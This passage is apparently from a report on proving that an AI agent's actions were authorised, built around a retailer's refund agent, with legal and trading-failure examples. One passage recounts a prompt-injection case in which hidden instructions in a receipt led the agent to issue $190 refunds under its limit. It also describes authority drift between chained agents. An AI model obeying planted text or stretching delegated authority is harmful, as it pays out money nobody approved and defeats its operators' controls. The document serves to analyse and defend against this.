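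The ministry also argues that the convictions resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a new presumption could not prevent. This argument is only partly convincing. The Post Office did withhold evidence, but withholding it was effective because the presumption let the prosecution win without showing that Horizon worked. The ministry accepts that a change could help defendants to question computer evidence.

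PROBabLE Futures (2025), a university research project on AI in criminal justice, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated, so returning to the old law would not necessarily solve the problem. The ministry's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), closed in April 2025. In September 2026 it was still listed as closed, with no outcome, and the presumption remains the law.

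Courts also depend on fragile software. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to revelations in August 2025 that the English courts service had covered up a fault that lost or overwrote evidence, or made it appear lost.

### Do detailed logs create liability?

Some lawyers advise companies to record less, because an opponent can demand any record that exists. The advice has some merit, since a log can prove that the agent underpaid customers, that an alert went unread for six days, or that an engineer had asked for a fix in May. Logs can also be expensive to search and hand over, and an intruder can steal them. Wityak has seen companies get into trouble with both regulators and insurers because their own documents called for a control that nobody had installed.

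She still advises against writing less. If a company decides not to fix a risk at once, it should record why, what safeguards apply in the meantime, and when it will review the decision. This seems right because a dated reason is easier to defend than a warning nobody followed up or no record at all, though someone does have to carry out the review on that date.

In the case of the reversed restocking fee, the retailer needed the customers' complaints on file to tell broken goods from unwanted ones. Without them, it might have had to offer $12 to all 997 customers to be sure of repaying everyone it had underpaid, which would have cost about $12,000 instead of $2,900. Having no records wouldn't have protected the retailer from claims, because customers would still have had their own messages and bank statements.

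The case for recording less is much stronger for free text than for the facts of an action. A refund's amount, order, time, approval and policy version take up almost no space, reveal fairly little about the customer and are enough to answer most questions in a dispute. Full conversations and photographs cost more to protect and contain far more that an opponent or a thief could use, so it makes sense to keep them for less time. The retailer should set retention periods before any dispute and follow them consistently. If it starts deleting records earlier than usual after receiving a lawyer's letter, a court may infer that it meant to destroy evidence.

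## Why a record of an action does not show that it was authorised

A complete and genuine log can prove that an agent made a refund without showing whether anyone had authorised it. People give authorisation before the action, often in a conversation or document that the agent's software never accesses, so the log may not include it.

Suppose the agent refunds $350 for an office chair that arrived with a broken base. The retailer requires a supervisor's approval above $200. Supervisors give it by telephone, and a support employee then tells the agent to go ahead. The log has every field a reviewer could want, the refund matches the processor's record, no rule flags it, and the customer never complains. Two different histories could have produced this record:

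| Time | First history | Second history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:05 | The employee phones the supervisor, who agrees to $350 | The employee phones the supervisor, who doesn't answer |
| 14:10 | The employee types "approved, go ahead" | Same |
| 14:11 | The agent refunds $350 | Same |
| Next morning | The log matches the processor's record | Same |

The refund was authorised only in the first history, but the trace, the hash chain and the reconciliation are identical in both.

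### The argument

1. An action is authorised only if someone entitled to allow it made a grant beforehand, and that grant covered the action and was still in force when it happened.
2. An execution log contains what the agent received, what it requested and what happened as a result.
3. Two histories, one with a grant and one without, can therefore leave the same log.
4. A check that uses only the log must give the same answer for both histories.
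5. The correct answers differ.

It follows that no check of the log alone can establish that the action was authorised. In symbols, let L(h) be the log that a history h leaves, and let A(h) be 1 if the action was authorised and 0 if it wasn't:

L(h₁) = L(h₂), but A(h₁) = 1 and A(h₂) = 0

So no function f can satisfy f(L(h)) = A(h) for every history h. Since f can be any procedure for judging authorisation from the log, a better LLM judge or a more careful reviewer doesn't help. Adding fields to the log helps only if one of them contains evidence of the grant. This is the practical lesson of the undecidable rules that Nian and colleagues describe.

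If the application's code rejects every refund above $200 that lacks a supervisor's signed approval, the second history can't occur, so the refund is evidence that a supervisor approved it. An engineer might raise this as an objection to the third premise, and it is a good reason to enforce limits in code. But an auditor needs more than the log to draw this conclusion. She has to know that the code was running that day, that no other route led to the processor, and whose signatures the code accepted.

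A statistician might reply that a clean log at least makes authorisation more likely. It does, but usually not by much. Suppose supervisors approve 95% of the refunds above $200, and the other 5% go out without approval. Suppose also that 98% of the approved refunds end up with a clean record (no flag and no dispute), compared with 80% of the unapproved ones. The chance that a refund with a clean record had approval is then:

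0.95 × 0.98 / (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 95.9%

The clean record raises the probability by less than one percentage point. Nearly all the confidence comes from the 95% figure, which the retailer can learn only from evidence about approvals.

### A valid credential

Retailers often treat a successful login as proof of permission in the everyday sense. A credential proves less than that, and what it proves depends on its type, as Surapani and colleagues show in their comparison of the mechanisms that agents use:

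| Credential | What its use shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed key for a service | The caller had the key | Who the caller was, and for which task |
| OAuth token, which gives a program limited access to an account | The account's owner or an administrator allowed this kind of access | Whether that covered this task, recipient or amount |
| OpenID Connect assertion | A particular person signed in | Whether she allowed this action |
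| Token tied to a private key | The caller also held the private key | Whether the agent used the token for its intended purpose |
| Workload identity | Which program made the request | On whose behalf it acted |

An OAuth permission such as "send email" doesn't specify the message, the recipient or the date the task ends. A company can combine several such permissions, but services have no widely adopted way to express a task that a person approved in ordinary language.

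Borrowed credentials make the record misleading. If an employee lets an agent use her token, an ordinary audit log will make it look as if she performed the action herself, as Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* points out. Shared accounts cause a similar problem. On 14 March, for example, an employee used the agent's credential to issue a $95 refund by hand. The retailer needs a separate identity for each agent, with a named owner, before it can check whether that agent had a grant.

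#### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse a credential it legitimately holds. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it stored usage statistics there. Users could choose the file for its debugging output, and one user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote the billing records.

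The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write. A log would have recorded a permitted program writing to a permitted directory. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from both the company and the user, and had no way to identify which one it was using for a particular write.

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection, in which an agent takes text it reads as an instruction, as a variant of this problem. The hidden instructions in the receipt of 7 June had no authority of their own, but the agent carried them out using the retailer's credential, and each $190 refund was below the agent's limit. The managers who set that limit had allowed refunds only to customers with genuine complaints, a condition the payment processor could not check.

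Authority can also grow as one agent passes work to another. A support agent might summarise a customer's complaint for the refund agent and leave out that the supervisor had approved only a partial refund. Surapani and colleagues call it authority drift when the access at the end of the chain is broader, or harder to trace, than the authority at the start. The remedy is to narrow the authority at every step. Macaroons are tokens that a holder can restrict further before passing them on. The support agent could pass on a token that allows one refund of up to $120, on one order, within the hour. This works only if the receiving system can interpret the restrictions, so the retailer would probably have to check them at its own gateway.

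### An "allow" from a policy engine

A policy engine is a program that compares a requested action with written rules and returns "allow" or "deny". Infosecurity Magazine recommends that a policy engine make the authorisation decision and record it with the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval. This is better than leaving the decision to the model, because an auditor can check whether the engine applied its rules correctly.

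But the rules must also be authorised. Suppose an engineer raises the limit from $200 to $2,000 to test the refund agent and forgets to change it back. The engine then correctly allows the $350 refund under a rule that no manager approved. To discover this, an auditor has to check who changed the rule, who was entitled to change it, and whether that person approved the change.

One could ask the same question about the manager, then about whoever appointed the manager, and so on. In practice the chain ends at something the parties already accept, such as a board resolution or the employment contract that defines a supervisor's job. The retailer needs a record of each link up to that point. The chain is usually short, and most of it stays the same for thousands of refunds.

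A sound rule can also give a wrong answer if its inputs are false. If the engine allows any refund marked "approved", and the application sets that mark whenever an employee types the word, the engine will allow the $350 refund in both histories.

### An approval entry

An entry reading "approved by supervisor" is stronger evidence of authorisation than a record of the action alone, but a reviewer still has to check what the supervisor approved, whether she had the authority to approve it, and whether the approval was still valid when the AI acted at 14:11.

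If the entry doesn't give an amount, the supervisor may have agreed to $250, not $350. If company policy lets her approve refunds of only up to $300, her approval of $350 does not authorise the refund, even if her signature is genuine, because nobody can grant more authority than they have. A supervisor who clicks "yes" without looking at the photograph has done her job badly, but she has still authorised the refund, provided the screen showed her what she was approving.

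Approvals can go out of date within minutes. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an application approves the payment of an invoice, and the company then puts the supplier on a blocklist. The agent's request is the same as before, but the approval no longer fits the situation. EffectMatch, their system for comparing approved and observed outcomes, handles this in two steps:

1. It ties each approval to its source, the current state of the task, the version of the plan, an expiry time and one particular execution. If any of these changes, the approval stops being valid.
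2. Just before the first step that could have a lasting effect, it marks the approval as used. A retry or a second program that presents the same approval gets a refusal. If the software crashes after this step, the approval stays used, so a restart can't lead to a second payment.

A log without these details can make one approval seem to cover several refunds. If the supervisor approves one $350 refund and the agent issues it twice, a reviewer who searches for an approval on that order will find the same one for both refunds.

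The retailer can create the approval record through a channel that the agent doesn't control. Auth0 describes one method, CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication). The application asks for permission, a prompt appears on a person's phone, and the application receives the token for the action only after that person approves. Each request leaves a sequence of events: initiated, pending, and then approved, denied or expired. Auth0 sells this service and reports no test of it, but the design is sensible because the approval has its own time and identifier and has to exist before the refund can start. The retailer must still send the prompt to someone whose approval limit covers the refund.

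### A good outcome

If the chair really was broken and the returns policy promised a full refund, the customer received exactly what the retailer owed her. The missing phone call still matters, because a refund can be correct without being authorised. A refund can also be authorised but wrong, as it would be if a supervisor approved $350 for a chair that was never damaged.

The retailer has a practical reason to judge whether a refund was right separately from whether it was authorised. It requires approval above $200 because employees and agents sometimes misjudge large claims. If it excuses every unapproved refund that turns out well, staff will learn that they can skip approval when they feel confident, even when they are wrong. The retailer may not need to correct the $350 refund, but it does need to address the missing approval.

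### Silence

The lack of a dispute is even weaker evidence of authorisation, because the people who might object often have no reason or no chance to do so. The customer got her money, and the finance team saw a log entry that matched the processor's record. The supervisor doesn't know that a refund went out in her name.

A person's silence is evidence of consent only if they knew about the action, could have objected and would normally have done so. The retailer could create these conditions by sending each supervisor a daily list of the refunds recorded under her name. If she reads the list and does not object to the $350 refund, that is some evidence that she approved it the day before. Her silence is weak evidence if she receives 60 lines a day and has never objected to one.

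### Acting first and justifying later

Some security systems deliberately let people act before anyone checks their authority. Dean Povey's *Optimistic Security* (1999) proposed this for emergencies, when refusing access may do more harm than wrongly allowing it. Users can exceed their normal permissions, and administrators later look for unreasonable uses and try to undo any damage.

Cederquist, Corin and colleagues (2007), in *Audit-based compliance control*, worked out a formal version. People who own documents write policies that allow others to use them. An auditor can later ask a user to justify an action, and the user has to supply a logical proof that a policy allowed it. For the chair, the proof would be short:

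1. Company policy lets supervisors approve refunds of up to $500.
2. A supervisor approved this $350 refund at 14:05.
3. The agent made the refund at 14:11, so it was authorised.

In the second history, the second line is false and the employee can't prove her case. In these systems, the justification is given and checked after the action, but its premises are grants that existed before the action.

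Emergency access in hospitals works in a similar way. A doctor who isn't assigned to an unconscious patient can open the patient's record by giving a reason, which staff often call "breaking the glass". The hospital has authorised clinicians in advance to do this when care requires it, and reviewers later check whether that condition was met.

In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006), Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg examined a month of logs from hospitals in central Norway whose record system let staff exceed their usual access rights if they gave a reason. Of the 12,258 users, 43% did so, and they opened the records of 54% of the 99,352 patients this way. The log contained about 295,000 such accesses. At one minute each, checking them would take about 4,900 hours, or a month's work for some 30 people.

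Røstad and Edsberg concluded that these uses were far too common to count as exceptions. The log was huge and its reasons were often predefined or uninformative, which made it infeasible to audit for misuse. The high numbers are more likely to mean that normal rights were too narrow for ordinary hospital work than that staff were snooping, and Røstad and Edsberg used the more informative reasons as a starting point for better rules. But for most of these accesses, nobody could have determined afterwards whether the condition for emergency access had been met.

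The retailer could write a similar rule for its agent, for example one that lets it refund up to $400 for broken goods if no supervisor answers within 30 minutes, and requires a person to review every such refund the next day. If these conditions held, the $350 refund would have been authorised even though nobody approved it individually. The retailer should count how often the agent uses the exception. If it covers half of all large refunds, the retailer has in effect raised the limit to $400, and a manager should decide whether to accept that.

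### Ratification

The law offers what looks like a stronger counterexample. Under ratification, a principal can adopt an act that someone performed on its behalf without authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US common law that courts often follow, sets out the conditions in its fourth chapter:

- The actor acted, or claimed to act, on the principal's behalf.
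- The principal existed at the time of the act and has the legal capacity to adopt it.
- The principal knows the material facts, or knowingly takes the risk of not knowing them.
- The principal adopts the whole act and doesn't pick out the favourable parts.
- The principal does so before a delay would be unfair to the other side, for example before the other side has withdrawn.

A principal can ratify an unauthorised act by saying so, or by conduct from which others can reasonably infer consent. Suppose a manager learns on 2 April that nobody approved the $350 refund and decides to let it stand. If she knows the facts, the refund now has the legal effects of an authorised one, and the retailer can't demand the money back from the customer on the ground that approval was missing. If the employee had hidden from her that the chair was undamaged, her decision would not normally bind the retailer.

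Ratification changes the legal consequences of an act from then on, and to some extent retroactively, but it can't change what happened at 14:11. The Restatement says that the law treats the act "as if" the actor had had authority, which implies that the actor did not have it. Ratification also can't take away rights that other people acquired in the subject matter beforehand.

The retailer should therefore store the manager's decision as a new entry dated 2 April and link it to the refund. Backdating the approval to March would falsify the record and hide the missed phone call from anyone checking how often employees skip the procedure.

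These rules are written for people and organisations. The Restatement's comments treat computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them, so the refund agent is not an agent in the legal sense. In the example, the manager ratifies the employee's unauthorised act.

#### Apparent authority

A principal can also be bound by an act it never allowed or adopted. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, this happens when the other party reasonably believed the actor had authority, and that belief came from something the principal said or did. If a shop owner puts someone behind the counter, customers may assume he can sell the goods, even if the owner privately told him to sell nothing that day.

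The retailer's official chat page gives customers a similar impression. If the agent promises a customer $350 there, and the page doesn't mention a $200 limit, a court might well hold the retailer to the promise, either by applying apparent authority by analogy or by treating the program's message as the retailer's own statement. Neither ruling would be a finding that a supervisor approved the refund. A legal department that marks such a refund "valid" should specify whether it means that the retailer has to pay or that someone had authorised the payment.

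### When several parties have to agree

Even when one party has clearly given permission for an action, the action may also need permission from another. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, concerns an agent that had the customer's permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an optional assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity had agreed to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies reached terms, and had then sent them in without telling Amazon.

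The assistant also didn't identify itself. Browsers normally send websites a short label called a user-agent string, and Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal that an AI agent was active. To Amazon, a visit by the assistant could therefore look like a customer using her own account in an ordinary browser.

In March 2026, a federal district judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's customer accounts. She found that Amazon would probably win under computer-access law because the customer's permission didn't replace Amazon's own, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. Her ruling followed an older case in which Facebook had told Power Ventures to stay away. Power Ventures was liable for continuing to access Facebook, even though Facebook's users had agreed to Power Ventures' service.

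On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) reasoned for the court that the customer accesses Amazon's computers and the assistant is her tool, so Perplexity itself probably doesn't access them. The court therefore didn't have to decide whether her permission was enough. Smith limited the ruling to computer-access law and the facts of the case, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

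In September, the appeals court turned down Amazon's request to reconsider (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, alleging that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). On 1 December, the district judge dismissed parts of that complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

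Reasonable people disagree about who should have a say here. If every website can veto a customer's choice of software, large shops can shut out competitors, and Smith warned that a ban would "impair consumer choice". Without that veto, a shop has to accept automated visitors it considers unsafe. Courts and legislators have to settle this, and they can't do so from a log of the assistant's clicks.

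If a customer's own AI assistant asks the retailer for the $350, the customer decides whether the assistant may make the request, the retailer decides in its terms whether to deal with such assistants, and the supervisor decides whether to pay. A record of one of these decisions is not evidence of the other two.

### What to capture before execution

The retailer can avoid most of these problems by recording the grant separately and before the refund. For the office chair, the record might contain:

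| Item | Example | What it lets a later check rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who made the grant | Supervisor's own signed approval | An employee or program approving in her name |
| Why she was entitled to | Rule no. 7: supervisors may approve up to $500 | An approval above her limit |
| Who may act on it | The refund agent, version 2.1 | Use by another agent |
| Scope | One refund of $350, order 60417, original card | A different amount, order or recipient |
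| Period | 14:05 to 15:05 | An approval that had expired |
| What she saw | Complaint, photograph and amount | A misleading prompt |
| Delegation | Support agent to refund agent | Authority that grew on the way |
| Other consents | The processor's terms of service | A missing agreement from another party |
| Identifier | Approval no. 8812, marked as used at 14:11 | One approval covering two refunds |

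Two further records are easy to forget. If the supervisor can withdraw her approval, the retailer has to store withdrawals as carefully as approvals, or a reviewer will find the approval and miss its cancellation. The retailer also needs evidence that the approval came before the refund. An outsider who received the approval's hash at 14:06 can confirm this later, but a date the retailer entered itself proves little in a dispute.

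For a standing grant, the same information has to be recorded only once. For refunds up to $200, the retailer can store the manager's signed decision with its limit, conditions and dates, and cite its version number in each refund's record. Only the few refunds above $200 then require extra work.

### Three possible verdicts

With these records, a later check can find the $350 refund consistent with a grant, inconsistent with one, or undecidable. It is consistent if there is an unused approval for $350 on that order, from a supervisor with a high enough limit, that was in force at 14:11. It is inconsistent if the approval was for $250, had expired, or came from someone without the power to give it. It is also inconsistent if there is no approval on record and the retailer can show that its register of approvals is complete. If the retailer can't show this, an approval may exist somewhere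 else, and the case is undecidable. The office chair refund remains undecidable if the only evidence is the employee's "approved, go ahead".

"Consistent with a grant" is deliberately weaker than "authorised". Someone may have stolen the supervisor's signing key, or the retailer may have taken away her power to approve refunds that morning without updating the register. A match between two records doesn't rule out such problems, though a reviewer can reduce the doubt with further evidence.

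The retailer should report all three verdicts. Suppose a check of March's 200 refunds above $200 finds 170 consistent with a grant, 4 inconsistent and 26 undecidable. A manager who leaves out the undecidable ones can claim that 98% complied. Even if the other 174 verdicts are right, the true share could be anywhere from 85% to 98%, depending on those 26 cases. The retailer can also use the undecidable cases to find out which records to start keeping, because each case lacks a specific one.

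### Why financial regulators require checks before a trade

Stock markets keep some of the most accurate transaction records in the world, but US regulators don't consider checking those records sufficient. In November 2010, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which applies to broker-dealers that send orders to an exchange or give customers access to one. Their systems must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and reject orders that are probably mistakes, judging by their price, size or similarity to earlier orders.

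With limited exceptions, the broker-dealer must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. A customer therefore can't raise the limit on its own orders, just as the refund agent shouldn't be able to edit the $200 rule. The SEC also kept checks after the trade, and surveillance staff must receive reports immediately after execution.

A 2012 failure at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, shows what can happen without the earlier check. While its engineers were installing new software on eight servers that sent orders to the exchanges, a technician missed one server. On the morning of 1 August, a setting meant for the new software activated old, unused code on that server. The old code was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but years earlier engineers had moved the function that counted the filled shares, so the code kept sending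 orders.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned the 212 customer orders that went through this server into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million. All the trades went out under Knight's valid access to the markets, and the exchanges recorded them accurately. Neither the customers nor Knight had authorised any trades beyond those needed to fill the 212 orders, but most of the trades stood, and Knight had to pay for them.

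Knight's staff could monitor the firm's positions on a screen after each trade, but the tool sent no automatic alerts. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the software that sent the orders. In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule.

With perfect records, Knight's managers could have seen exactly how they had lost the money. A limit in the order software would have prevented most of the loss, because trading past the limit would have required a new decision from someone entitled to raise it. The retailer can use the same design for its refund agent, although the agent works far more slowly. If the agent normally refunds about $1,100 an hour, the code that calls the processor could hold all further refunds once the hourly total reaches $5,000, until a named manager allows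 more. Her decision would be on record before the next refund goes out.
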